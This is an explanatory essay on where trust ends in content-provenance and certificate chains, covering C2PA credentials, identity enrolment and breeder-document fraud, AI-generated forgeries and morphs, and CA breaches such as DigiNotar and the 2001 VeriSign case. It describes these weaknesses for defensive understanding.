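# Where to anchor trust in content provenance and model attestation when the underlying credentials can be forged

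## What a trust anchor is and how a chain of trust fails

Content provenance is the record of what made a photograph, video, sound recording or document, when it was made, and what people changed in it afterwards. In model attestation, hardware or software issues signed statements about which AI model a file contains or a server is running. Both depend on digital signatures, and a signature is of little use to someone who does not know whose it is. So the verifier, who may be a person or their software, looks for another signed statement that ties the signature to a named party, then checks who signed that statement, and so on. This chain of checks has to end at something the verifier accepts without further proof, which is called the trust anchor.

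*Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) defines a trust anchor as a public key with attached data that limits what the key can be used for. A relying party (the person or system that acts on a credential after checking it) uses the anchor to check signatures. Reddy and Wallace add that anchors have "only local significance". Each relying party has its own set, which it or whoever manages its software chose. A web browser and a newsroom's picture-checking tool can hold different sets, so a file that passes in one can fail in the other.

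### What the camera signs

Suppose a broadcaster's photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that signs its pictures. The file carries a Content Credential, a signed record of its origin and edits. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A reader opens the file in a validator, software that checks Content Credentials.

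The lowest layer is a hash. A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short string from it, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government standard, calls a message digest. With SHA-256, one of the functions C2PA allows, the string is always 256 bits long. Changing one pixel produces a very different digest, and nobody knows how to build a second file with the same digest. But computing a hash requires no secret, so a forger who alters the photo can compute a new digest as easily as the camera computed the old one. The digest therefore needs a signature.

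A digital signature uses a pair of matched numbers: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. RSA, one of the approved algorithms, works like this in miniature. The signer picks two secret primes, 3 and 11, publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3, and uses the primes to work out a private exponent, 7. If the digest is 4, the signature is the remainder of 4⁷ divided by 33, which is 16. The verifier takes 16³, which is 4,096, divides by 33 and gets remainder 4, the digest. Anyone could recover the private exponent here by splitting 33 into 3 and 11. C2PA's minimum for the product is 2,048 bits, a number of about 617 digits, and no one has managed to split one of those. (Real signatures also pad the digest before the arithmetic.)

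NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances that a valid signature gives the verifier, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The first assumes that the key belongs to the claimed signatory. Barker, in *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, treats the identity of the key's owner as a separate assurance, which the verifier has to get by other means. On its own, a valid signature proves only that a particular key signed particular bytes. It doesn't prove that the signer is honest, or that a street shown flooded in a signed photo really flooded. The photographer may have pointed the camera at a film set or a computer screen, and an uncompromised camera will sign that image too.

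A Content Credential applies these tools to a set of statements, such as the make of camera, a thumbnail and the edits. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), calls each statement an assertion. According to C2PA's guide to common questions (2025), every credential must have two particular assertions. One records actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other, the hard binding, holds a hash of the picture. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the claim signature is the camera's signature over the claim. If someone alters a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hard binding. If they also change the hard binding to match the altered picture, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature fails.

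Many credentials also carry a timestamp, a signed statement from a timestamp authority that it saw a given hash at a given time. Without one, the credential stops validating when the signer's certificate expires, because nobody can show that the signature was made before then.

"These bytes" means only the bytes that were hashed. In a JPEG the credential sits inside the file it describes, so the camera cannot hash the whole file and has to leave a gap. C2PA lets a camera leave other gaps, for instance around location data that a photographer may want to remove later. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) put a false location into a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, which had left its GPS data in such a gap. The validator they used displayed the false location without a warning.

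### Who stands behind the key

A certificate ties a public key to a name. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*, the applicant writes a request containing the public key and the organisation's details, and signs it with the private key to show that they hold it. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that signs certificates, vets the details and then signs the public key. The validator then has to decide whether to trust the CA's signature.

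A certificate for a camera or an app names a product, which C2PA requires the maker to document first. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the maker signs a legal agreement and submits evidence, including how the product generates and stores its keys. The certificate then records one of two assurance levels. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) describes an initial phase in which makers simply assert that they meet the requirements. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification still relied largely on self-reporting, with no examination of source code. A camera's certificate therefore depends partly on the maker's own claims.

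The trust list sits above the CA and names the certificate authorities whose certificates a verifier accepts. C2PA keeps one and requires every validator to include it. Nobody whose signature the validator could check vouches for C2PA itself. The certificates at the top are typically self-signed, and Reddy and Wallace point out that such a certificate gives no useful way to establish that its contents are true. People gain confidence in it through some other channel, often by comparing its hash with one from an authoritative source. The chain ends in a human decision to rely on C2PA's choice of authorities.

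The newsroom crops the picture, keeps the camera's credential in the file as an "ingredient", and signs the new version as the publisher. This signature leads to a different anchor, the list of verified news publishers kept by IPTC, the International Press Telecommunications Council. IPTC's policy of November 2026 accepts certificates from five named CAs. C2PA lists authorities and so accepts any signing certificate they issue, whereas IPTC lists each publisher's certificate individually. IPTC (2024) wrote that it verifies only that publishers are "who they say they are", and that it will not revoke a certificate for editorial reasons.

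C2PA grades a credential as Well-Formed, Valid or Trusted. A Well-Formed credential follows the format's rules. A Valid one also has a signature that checks out and a certificate that the validator has not found to be revoked. A Trusted one meets both of these standards, and its certificate leads to an anchor the validator holds. Because a validator may hold C2PA's list but not IPTC's, the broadcaster's picture can be Trusted in one validator and only Valid in another, with both working correctly. A forger can reach Valid by setting up a private certificate authority at home.

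### The branch made of paper

Software can check every link below the anchor. But the CA signed the broadcaster's certificate because someone at the CA was satisfied that the broadcaster exists and that the applicant works for it. This check, called enrolment, relies on documents outside the chain.

SSL.com, one of the certificate authorities on C2PA's list, says in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that it confirms business registration, operational existence and authorised contact details. Proof, another certificate authority, accepts requests for organisation certificates only from individuals it has already vetted. It then verifies the legal entity, and then checks that the individual may act for it. IPTC vets publishers itself. Under its credential policy, an "authorised officer" applies and must send documents proving current employment and either a seat in the organisation's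 top governing body or authority from that body. Delegates whom IPTC already knows can skip the documents. In the first phase of the programme, IPTC's final confirmation may be an email from its managing director.

The officer proves their identity with a passport or a driving licence. The office that issued it required an older document, in many countries a birth certificate. Security specialists call this a breeder document because people use it to obtain other identity documents. The birth certificate in turn relies on a registrar, who recorded what a parent or a hospital reported.

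So the flood picture has two anchors. One is the trust list, which the validator consults every time. The other is whatever evidence a clerk accepted at enrolment. The validator has no access to that evidence, because the certificate contains the clerk's conclusion without it.

### Five ways it goes wrong

1. A false applicant gets a genuine credential. Someone with forged company papers obtains a certificate in a broadcaster's name.
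2. An issuer is compromised. In 2011 intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves certificates in the names of companies such as Google.
3. A device signs what it should not. Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image.
4. A key is extracted. An attacker copies the private key out of a camera and signs files on a laptop.
5. A validator accepts what it should reject. Nikon revoked the Z6 III's certificate in November 2025, and Golaszewski and colleagues later found Adobe's Inspect tool still reporting the signature on Horshack's image as valid.

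The damage varies a great deal. A false applicant gets a certificate for one name, but intruders at an issuer can create certificates for every name it may certify, and every validator that holds the issuer as an anchor will accept them. This is why the limits that Reddy and Wallace attach to an anchor matter. They describe a key installed only to check timestamps, which other programs sharing the same store of anchors could wrongly use to check certificates. An attacker who tricks a camera into signing needs a camera and must repeat the trick for each picture, whereas one who extracts the key can sign any number of files.

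In all of these cases except the validator's own mistake, the signature and certificate are genuine, so a validator that follows every rule reports the forgery as Trusted. The remedy is revocation, in which the issuer declares that a certificate must no longer be accepted. Revocation only helps if validators check for it, and C2PA makes that check optional. A second tool, Verifieddit, did report the signature on Horshack's image as invalid, but neither tool reported the revocation, so a reader who tried both would have seen contradictory results with no explanation.

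### Forging a likeness and forging a signature

Generative models forge likenesses, not signatures. Golaszewski and colleagues note that a single person can now fabricate convincing images of real events, people and documents in bulk. Such a fake only has to be close enough to convince, whereas a signature has to be exactly right. In the miniature example the correct signature was 16. A signature of 15 fails because 15³ leaves remainder 9 where the verifier needs 4. Training a model on a million genuine signatures would not help it produce the next one, because that takes the private key.

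Generative AI therefore defeats any step where a person or a classifier judges appearance. On the paper branch that is nearly every step, including the passport scan, the letter confirming an officer's appointment, the face on a video call and the voice that answers when the CA rings back. The same weakness applies when an editor judges whether an unsigned flood picture looks real. Generative AI does not help a forger defeat the hash, the signature or the trust list. But an applicant who deceives the clerk with a generated letter receives a genuine certificate, and the applicant's signatures then verify as valid.

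AI that finds flaws in software threatens the chain differently, because it can target the camera's firmware, the CA's issuing system and the validator's code without producing a likeness of anything. NIST warns that conformance to its signature standard does not make a particular implementation secure. Golaszewski and colleagues similarly judged C2PA's cryptography well tested but the way the specifications put it together faulty. The defences hardly overlap, since firmware bugs have to be patched, while forged identity papers and letters of appointment have to be caught by closer examination.

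A mathematical attack on the signature algorithm would be the exception, since it would let someone compute signatures without the key. C2PA partly provides for this with a list of algorithms that validators must still support for old files but that no one may use to sign new ones. That list is empty in the January 2026 edition.

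## Checking applicants: breeder documents and what AI forgeries change

A forger who cannot forge a broadcaster's signature can still apply for a certificate in the broadcaster's name. Passport fraudsters have long done the same. CEN's *Personal identification* (2025), a technical specification from the European standards committee, explains that passports are hard to forge but the papers people use to get them are usually easier, so fraudsters forge those papers and use them to get a genuine passport from the state.

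Suppose a man wants a passport in the name of Daniel Reed, who was born in 1960 and died as a child. He forges a birth certificate with Reed's details and a driving licence that pairs Reed's name with his own photograph. At the passport office, a clerk compares the form with the papers and the photograph with the man's face, and everything matches. The office then issues a passport with the proper paper and security printing and a chip that carries the state's signature. He can now cross borders as Reed, open a bank account and apply for more identity documents. Nobody who inspects the passport will find a forgery, because the passport is real and only the birth certificate and driving licence were forged.

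According to CEN, a fraudster can counterfeit a birth certificate, alter a genuine one, use somebody else's, or give a registrar forged evidence so that the registrar issues a genuine certificate with false contents. The use of somebody else's certificate is hard to detect because birth certificates usually have no photograph or other feature that ties them to their holder. Counterfeiters also benefit because layouts differ between countries and often between towns.

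### Nine passports from eleven applications

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, tested the State Department's checks on passport applicants for its report *Undercover Tests Reveal Significant Vulnerabilities in State's Passport Issuance Process* (2009). Between July and December 2008, one undercover investigator applied for four passports under four names, using birth certificates and driving licences that GAO had made with off-the-shelf software and materials. He applied three times at a post office, where staff accept applications for the department, and once at the department's own office in Washington. He got all four passports, the slowest in eight days and the fastest on the day he applied. On one form he gave the Social Security number of a man who had died in 1965. On another he gave the number of a five-year-old, although his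 documents put his age at 53.

For the Washington application, he showed a genuine District of Columbia identity card, which the city had issued a few weeks earlier after he presented counterfeit documents. In January 2009 he bought an airline ticket in one of the invented names, checked in with the matching passport and walked through security at a major airport. He then left and cancelled the ticket.

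GAO tried again the next year. Kutz (2010), in *Undercover Tests Show Passport Issuance Process Remains Vulnerable to Fraud*, told a Senate subcommittee that GAO had filed seven applications, six at post offices and one in Washington. The State Department issued five passports but had two of them pulled from the mail before they reached GAO. The applications contained many signs of fraud. One applicant was 62 and had a Social Security number issued in 2009. One form combined a California mailing address, a West Virginia home address and a Washington phone number. The three passports that GAO received all had the same investigator's photograph.

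The department caught one application after an examiner thought that, taken as a whole, it looked like an impostor's, and a fraud manager in Florida judged its birth certificate counterfeit. Another stood out because its Social Security number was so new. Officials asked Florida's records office about a birth certificate, realised they were looking at a GAO test, and ran a face search that found the two passports already in the post. The department didn't normally run such searches, though according to Kutz it could have used the same one on the three passports it had already delivered.

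Eleven applications are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the tests are more than fifteen years old. They were also easier to catch than a careful fraudster's applications would be, because they contained more clues. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, quoted a State Department official who conceded that "we did not catch all seven fraudulent applications" and partly blamed the volume of work, about 13.5 million passport books and cards that year.

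Real criminals were doing the same thing at the time. Between July 2005 and August 2008, the State Department and the FBI identified 112 people who had obtained passports with dead Americans' birth certificates. According to GAO, the agencies found them by matching passport records against state death records. The group included fugitives and sex offenders. Fraud with Puerto Rican birth certificates was so common that in December 2009 the island's government passed a law cancelling every certificate issued before July 2010.

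### What the examiner has to establish

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets passport standards. Its *ICBWG Update* (2015) lists five things a passport office should establish before it issues a document: that the identity is not fictitious, that its owner is alive, that the applicant is the owner, that nobody else is claiming the identity, and that the applicant uses it in the community.

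GAO's applications failed these tests. One used the identity of a man who had died in 1965, and another used that of a five-year-old. The investigator was claiming several identities at once. A supposed 62-year-old had a Social Security number issued only the previous year and no history of using it. The post office clerks followed their procedure, which was to compare the form line by line with the birth certificate and the licence. That comparison meets none of the five objectives, because it only establishes that the applicant's documents are consistent with one another.

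*Evidence of Identity* (Oladele, 2018), a presentation by an ICAO regional officer, describes a chain that runs from birth registration to identity documents to the border. In practice every link has weaknesses, which pass down the chain, though the traditional view is that enough effort can secure each link. Oladele recommends that examiners aim for a level of confidence instead of proof, and look at evidence outside the chain, such as school and hospital records, the electoral roll, and how long someone has kept the same address or phone number. The first encounter is especially important because every later one builds on it.

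Today, an image of a 2011 utility bill sent by the applicant is close to worthless as evidence of a long-standing identity. The bill is evidence if the utility company confirms it, because confidence depends on the company that keeps the record.

ICAO has since revised its guide on evidence of identity. Its *Technical Advisory Group on the Traveller Identification Programme (TAG/TRIP) Fifth Meeting Report* (2025) records that the group endorsed the new edition, which includes a red, amber and green scale for countries to grade their own practice and incorporates CEN's specification, the only international standard on birth certificates. The published guide is dated July 2026. Caseworkers at UKVI, the British visa and immigration service, apply similar tests. They check that the identity exists and belongs to the applicant, and that the applicant is a live person.

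### Two certificates for "Microsoft Corporation"

On 29 and 30 January 2001, VeriSign, a major certificate authority, issued two code-signing certificates to someone who falsely claimed to work for Microsoft. Both named the owner as "Microsoft Corporation", according to Microsoft's *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates Pose Spoofing Hazard* (2001). VeriSign's signatures on them were genuine, and the impostor held the private keys.

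Windows offered some protection by showing a warning and asking the user's permission before it ran a program signed with a certificate new to the computer, even if the user had already chosen to trust Microsoft's other certificates. But the warning named Microsoft as the signer, and Microsoft acknowledged that even a security-conscious user might agree to run the program. The surest way to spot the false certificates was to open them and check the dates, since no real Microsoft certificate had been issued on those two days.

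VeriSign was not obviously careless. In IT World Canada's *VeriSign issues false Microsoft digital certificates*, VeriSign vice president Mahi DeSilva says that applicants had to supply company details, separate verifiable information and separate billing information, and that two people looked at every application. DeSilva attributed the mistake to human failure in confirming the applicant's identity but gave no details, citing a request from the FBI. An audit in March found the error, and VeriSign told Microsoft in the middle of that month, about six weeks after issuing the certificates. Neither company knew of any malicious program signed with them.

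VeriSign revoked both certificates and added them to its public revocation list, but its software-signing certificates did not include the list's address, so browsers could not find it. Microsoft then wrote an update for every version of Windows since 1995, and included its own copy of the list in the update.

DeSilva pointed out that VeriSign had issued 500,000 certificates by the same process and that these were the only two known to be fraudulent. That rate of one in 250,000 doesn't show how well the process caught impostors, because nearly all the applicants were presumably honest, and a process that checked nothing would also have made few mistakes with them. Judging the process would require knowing how many impostors applied and how many VeriSign turned away, which DeSilva did not say. If there had been only three attempts to pass as Microsoft that winter, the process would have failed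 in two-thirds of them.

### What generative models do to remote checks

The GAO investigator had to print his papers and present them in person at a counter, but many organisations now enrol people remotely. The applicant photographs a document, takes a selfie and perhaps records a short video, so the examiner sees only data that the applicant could have changed.

*Visual breeder and travel document authenticator* (Bouma, Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the Dutch research organisation TNO developed with the immigration service and the border police. According to the paper, birth and marriage certificates have few security features, so stamps and signatures matter a great deal. One part of the software estimates how a stamp was put on the paper, since an inkjet-printed stamp is suspicious. It was right 92% to 96% of the time on a tidy set of samples, but only 67% to 85%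 of the time on a more varied set, closer to what an immigration office receives.

Even these figures may overstate how well the software works. The varied set had 254 stamps, only 48 of them real ink stamps, and the team kept a tenth of the set for testing. If the test samples had the same mix, a program that labelled every stamp "not ink" would have scored about 81%, while the software scored 67% at telling ink from non-ink. The comparison would be unfair if the team's score weighted the two answers equally. Bouma and colleagues expect more training data to help a lot. But their test included no AI-made forgeries, and software of this kind needs ink on paper. When an applicant uploads a picture of a certificate that never existed on paper, the software can analyze only pixels, and an image generator can learn to reproduce the texture of ink.

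Face morphing can work even when all the applicant's papers are genuine. A fraudster blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. One of them applies for a passport with their own birth certificate and the blended photograph, and either can then travel on the passport, because the picture is close enough to both faces to pass a border guard or a face recognition system. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance from NIST, Ngan and Grother (2025) write that people can make morphs with little skill using phone apps, desktop software or generative AI. A blend of a man and a woman tends to look wrong to an alert official, but a blend of two women of similar age and the same race is much harder to notice. Touching up the picture, or printing and rescanning it, can remove the remaining traces.

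Since 2019, NIST has tested morph detectors on images their developers have never seen. Detectors that examine only the submitted photograph do well on morphs made with tools they were trained on, but their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds is "often very poor". Detectors that also have a trusted photograph of the traveller, such as one taken at the border, do about as well on unfamiliar tools as on familiar ones. CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* puts the accuracy of this second method between 72% and 90%. Enrolment offices often can't use it for first-time applicants because they have no trusted photograph to compare. Nobody knows how many morphs are already in circulation, and the known cases were found through ordinary border and immigration work.

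*Generative AI and the Rise of Credential Fraud in Digital Public Infrastructure*, an Alan Turing Institute report (Awudu, Hooper and colleagues, 2025), gives one measured figure for live video. It cites a 2024 experiment in which deepfake videos got past face recognition more than 80% of the time when the system had no robust liveness detection. Liveness detection tries to tell whether a living person is in front of the camera, for instance by asking them to turn their head. The experiment shows that face matching alone offers little protection against deepfakes, which matters to anyone buying a cheap identity check, but it doesn't show how well better services do.

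The other figures in the Turing report are counts and need more caution. The most striking is a 527% rise in high-risk synthetic identities in the UK between 2020 and 2023. A synthetic identity is an invented person, often assembled from real and false details. The count comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud detection, and depends on what the company classed as high-risk. It includes identities made with or without AI, and it stops in 2023, before the image and video generators of the last three years. The 300% rise in identity-related entries in the US government's database of software flaws between 2020 and 2025 measures reported flaws, not frauds. An estimate that synthetic identities cause up to 20% of credit losses at some institutions dates from 2019.

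The measurements show that particular checks fail under particular conditions, and the vendors' counts suggest that more people are attempting forgery. Neither gives the share of forged applications that a typical issuer now accepts. An issuer would have to measure its own rate by sending in forgeries, as GAO did.

### How the errors add up

The number of impostors who get credentials depends on both how many apply and how many the check catches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an issuer has 99,000 honest applicants and 1,000 impostors, and that its check passes every honest applicant and catches 95% of the impostors. The other 50 impostors get credentials, about 0.05% of all those issued. Now suppose that generative models make forgery so cheap that 10,000 impostors apply, and so convincing that the check catches only 70% of them. With the same number of honest applicants, 3,000 impostors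 get credentials, about 2.9% of all those issued.

| Impostors who apply | Share the check catches | False credentials issued | Share of all credentials issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 300 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 500 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 3,000 | 2.9% |

The drop from 95% to 70% raises the share of impostors who get through from 5% to 30%, a sixfold increase. With ten times as many attempts as well, the number of false credentials rises from 50 to 3,000. Later signature checks don't reduce that number. Only finding and revoking the false credentials does, and VeriSign took six weeks to find two false credentials.

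Impostors can also try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At a 30% pass rate, three attempts give a 66% chance. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real ones are not fully so, since a check that rejects a forgery for a definite reason will probably reject the same forgery tomorrow. An image generator weakens this protection because the forger can change the picture after each refusal. An issuer can restore it by recognising that the same person has applied before, as the State Department's face search did when it was eventually run.

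Tightening the check also flags more honest applicants. If it flags 5% of them, reviewers in the first scenario must examine 4,950 honest people and 950 impostors, so about five in six of the people they investigate are innocent. Ngan and Grother describe how a passport office might choose a threshold for its morph detector that keeps daily false alarms within what its staff can investigate, accepting that it will miss more morphs. The share of morphs caught therefore depends partly on how many staff the office assigns to review.

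### Checks that don't depend on how things look

The most direct alternative to inspecting pictures of documents is to check with whoever keeps the record. A passport office can send the details on a birth certificate to the registry and get back a yes or a no, which Oladele calls secure, effective and protective of privacy. Even a perfect forgery fails this check if the registry has no matching entry. In 2010 the State Department could not do this in real time, so its examiners had to judge birth certificates by appearance. The department told GAO that the certificates came in thousands of acceptable formats.

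But a matching entry establishes only that the birth took place. Someone who uses a dead child's birth certificate will match unless someone has linked birth and death records, as the FBI and the State Department did to find their 112 cases. The register can also be wrong. The fourth method CEN describes is to put false entries into it, and GAO's tests relied on something similar. GAO had invented the five-year-old for an earlier investigation and obtained a real Social Security number for the child. Checking only whether the number was genuine would not have exposed the 53-year-old, but comparing dates of birth would have.

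Some people are not covered by any register. A significant part of the world's population cannot reliably prove who they are, according to CEN, and they register in a new country with what they say about themselves and whatever papers they have. For places with weak records, Oladele suggests using information from village chiefs, elders and teachers, and staff who know local accents and dialects. This moves the anchor from a document to a person who knows the applicant. It works where people know each other, but it would be hard to copy for an online service that enrols strangers from ninety countries. An issuer that insists on a register or a passport excludes people whom no register covers, and it should count that as a drawback of the check.

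Reading a passport's chip replaces a judgement about a picture with a signature check. The chip holds the printed details and the holder's photograph, and the country that issued the passport has signed hashes of them. An applicant can hold the passport against a phone, and the credential issuer's software checks the signature against that country's certificate. No generator can produce a valid chip, for the same reason that none can produce a valid camera signature. ICAO runs a directory through which countries share the certificates. It relaunched the directory in March 2026 with new ways to check documents remotely by smartphone, according to Biometric Update's *ICAO updates e-passport verification platform with advance biometrics sharing options*.

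Somebody could still copy the signed data onto another chip, where the signature would also verify. Newer passports guard against this with a private key that never leaves the chip, which the chip uses to answer a challenge from the reader. According to ICAO, several countries build in this anti-cloning feature but leave out data that inspection systems need to run it, so the systems cannot tell whether the chip is genuine. Delegates at the same meeting discussed a more distant threat, that a quantum computer could derive a state's signing keys from its certificates and allow an attacker to issue passports at will. They agreed that states should issue passports with quantum-safe signatures by 2035.

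The larger limit is that the chip preserves any fraud or error from enrolment. GAO's 2010 passports were electronic, and their chips would have passed. A morphed photo that got past the passport office carries the state's signature, and a selfie of either person blended into it will match. Even when someone obtained the passport honestly and in their own name, the issuer still has to establish that the person holding the phone is the person on the chip, which again depends on live video, with its weaknesses.

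If an official takes the applicant's photo at the counter, nobody can submit a morph, and Ngan and Grother expect this to reduce the threat significantly. Deepfake video becomes irrelevant for the same reason. The drawback is that the applicant has to travel to the counter, or the issuer has to send someone. Supervised capture also doesn't verify the applicant's name. In 2008, GAO's investigator appeared before a clerk four times, with his own face and an accurate photograph, and was accepted under four different names. Supervision would have helped only if someone had then searched for that face among earlier applicants.

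The last alternative is to test what the applicant controls, without establishing who they are. Most web certificates work like this. The CA sends the applicant a random string, the applicant publishes it at an agreed place on the website or in the domain's public address records, and the CA fetches it. Someone who doesn't control the domain will normally fail, and AI-generated documents won't help them because the CA doesn't check any documents. The check costs almost nothing and the CA can repeat it every few weeks, whereas a passport office may not see the holder for ten years.

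Control of a domain can change hands, however. An attacker may hijack the domain, buy it when the owner forgets to renew it, or tamper with the network route between the CA and the site. CAs now fetch the string from several places on the internet to guard against route tampering. The check also doesn't establish whether the domain belongs to the organisation the reader has in mind, so a certificate for a misspelt version of a newspaper's address is still correct. This is no great problem for a reader who already knows the right address, and proof of control may serve that reader better than a company name they can't check.

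### Companies and named creators

A company that wants to sign Content Credentials faces some of these checks on its registration and others on the person who applies in its name. The registration is the easiest to check, since a CA can query the company register itself, but this check is also the least informative. An impostor will apply in the name of a real company, as when VeriSign issued certificates to someone posing as a Microsoft employee, and everything the register holds about that company is public, including the number to put on the form.

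The 2001 failure was in the link between the applicant and the company, which is also where generated evidence does the most damage. The CA does better if it chooses how to contact the company, by calling a number from an independent source instead of the application or by sending the random string to the company's own domain. Either way, the impostor has to break into something instead of just writing a letter. An impostor may also register a real company with a name very close to a broadcaster's, and this passes every check because the company exists and the applicant does represent it. A human reviewer who knows the industry may notice the similarity, but a register query will not reveal it.

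IPTC exempts delegates it already knows from paperwork, an arrangement close to Oladele's trusted referee. Years of acquaintance are harder to fabricate than a certificate of employment, but the exemption is safe only if IPTC is sure it is dealing with the person it knows. An attacker who takes over a known delegate's mailbox could pass as that delegate.

A passport office can tolerate some false passports because each serves one person, or two if the photo is a morph. One false news signing certificate in a major broadcaster's name could be used to sign any number of fabricated pictures, so catching 95% of false applications would be poor. Certificate issuers have few applicants, though, so they can spend an afternoon on each.

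Individual photographers and artists are harder to check because there are so many of them. The signature on a Content Credential usually belongs to the camera maker or the software company, so it doesn't establish who took the picture. The Creator Assertions Working Group, an industry group separate from C2PA, has written a specification for adding that information. Its identity assertion is another signed statement inside the credential, in which a named person or organisation vouches for a list of the other assertions. The list must include the hard binding, so nobody can move the statement to a different picture.

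An organisation with its own certificate can sign the assertion directly. Few individuals have one, so the specification also lets a service sign for them. The service collects evidence about the creator, such as a checked identity document, an employer, a website or a social media account, and signs a summary of it. Each entry records the kind of evidence, who checked it and when. This is a sensible design because a reader can tell whether someone verified a passport in March or only confirmed that the creator could log in to an Instagram account. A creator who prefers a pseudonym can rely on a social media account alone.

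Adobe's Content Authenticity app works along these lines. Creators can attach their names to their pictures after verifying their identity through LinkedIn, and can add social media accounts. LinkedIn leaves much of the identity checking to firms such as CLEAR and Persona, which examine a government document. So a name on a picture may rest on Adobe's signature, which rests on LinkedIn's report, which rests on a contractor's examination of a passport, which rests on a birth certificate. If the contractor has read the passport's chip, the weak points are the passport office and the match between the chip's photograph and the applicant's face. If it has looked at an image of a driving licence, it has made the same check as the post office clerk, but without seeing the applicant in person.

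## Choosing issuers and limiting the damage when one is compromised

Even if an issuer checks every applicant carefully, someone who breaks into its signing system can skip enrolment and produce false certificates. A validator accepts certificates from every issuer on its trust list, so a broadcaster that chose a careful issuer is still exposed to a break-in at any of the others. Web browsers work the same way, and in 2011 a break-in at one small Dutch certificate issuer put Google's users in Iran at risk.

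### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for websites, for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and for the Dutch government's online services. At the end of August 2011 it hired the security firm Fox-IT, which published an interim report within a week and a final one eleven months later.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report on the DigiNotar breach, traces the intruder's first entry to the company's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The eight servers that issued certificates were in a heavily secured room, on a network segment with no direct internet connection, but the firewall rules had many exceptions. The intruder moved from the web servers to the office network, tunnelled through to the certificate servers on 1 July, and eventually controlled all eight.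 According to the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), all the servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one username with a weak password gave access to all of them.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key. Staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. While a key was active, control of a server was enough to request signatures, so the intruder didn't need to steal the key. Some servers published signed revocation lists automatically, which required an active key. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had used the cards, except for the card for retail payment certificates, which had reportedly stayed in a vault.

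The first false certificate dates from 10 July. DigiNotar had a routine test that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the test wasn't working at the time. When staff restored it on 19 July, they found a mismatch. By 27 July DigiNotar had revoked 332 certificates and believed it had contained the intrusion.

DigiNotar had failed to revoke at least one forged certificate, which covered every subdomain of google.com. From early August an attacker used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by feeding false addresses to the servers that tell browsers where a site is. On 28 August a Gmail user there posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Chrome had a built-in list of the issuers it would accept for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. A browser without such a list would have accepted the certificate.

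Browsers could ask DigiNotar's server whether a certificate had been revoked, but this did not help. Prins explains that such a server normally answered "good" for any serial number it had no record of, including those of certificates DigiNotar didn't know existed. On 1 September DigiNotar began rejecting every unknown number.

Both reports list 531 fraudulent certificates. The interim report found no indication of more, but the final report, *Black Tulip*, calls its list non-exhaustive because the intruder had tampered with logs stored on the compromised servers. *Black Tulip* counts 298,140 affected internet addresses, close to the interim estimate of 300,000, but puts 95% of them in Iran, where the interim report had more than 99%. Most of the rest were proxies and similar relays, so the users behind them may well have been in Iran too. The address count only roughly indicates how many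 people were affected, since many can share one address and some old browsers never contacted the server that logged the addresses. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* mistakenly gives 344 as the number of domain names. That is the number of certificates that contained a domain name, and the final report found 53 distinct names.

DigiNotar's software may have been able to create certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Since nobody could reliably tell forged certificates from genuine ones, Fox-IT concluded that the affected authorities had to revoke everything they had issued and that software makers had to remove them from their trust lists. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust and took over DigiNotar's operations, and most browser makers that still trusted the company removed it. A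 court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

The government's services depended on DigiNotar. According to IEEE Spectrum, the interior minister said that visitors to government websites could not be sure they were on the right site, and the press reported that citizens should go back to pen and paper. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, more than three weeks after the government publicly rejected them. The tax administration kept some of its certificates even longer, with extra precautions. A relying party without a second issuer ready may have to keep using the compromised one.

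Comodo, a much larger authority, survived a similar attack in March 2011. The intruder broke into two Italian partners that checked applicants for Comodo and obtained nine certificates for Google, Microsoft, Skype, Yahoo and others. Comodo's own signing systems were intact and had a record of what they had issued, so the company could revoke those nine without affecting its other customers.

### Any issuer will do

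To illustrate how risk grows with the number of issuers, suppose that each issuer on a trust list has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that ten issuers all get through the year safely is 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 4.9%. With 100 issuers, it is 39%.

A forger needs to compromise only one issuer on the trust list. If 99 issuers are excellent and one has a password as weak as DigiNotar's, the forger will attack that one. Adding an issuer for its customers' convenience therefore raises the risk for every other issuer's customers.

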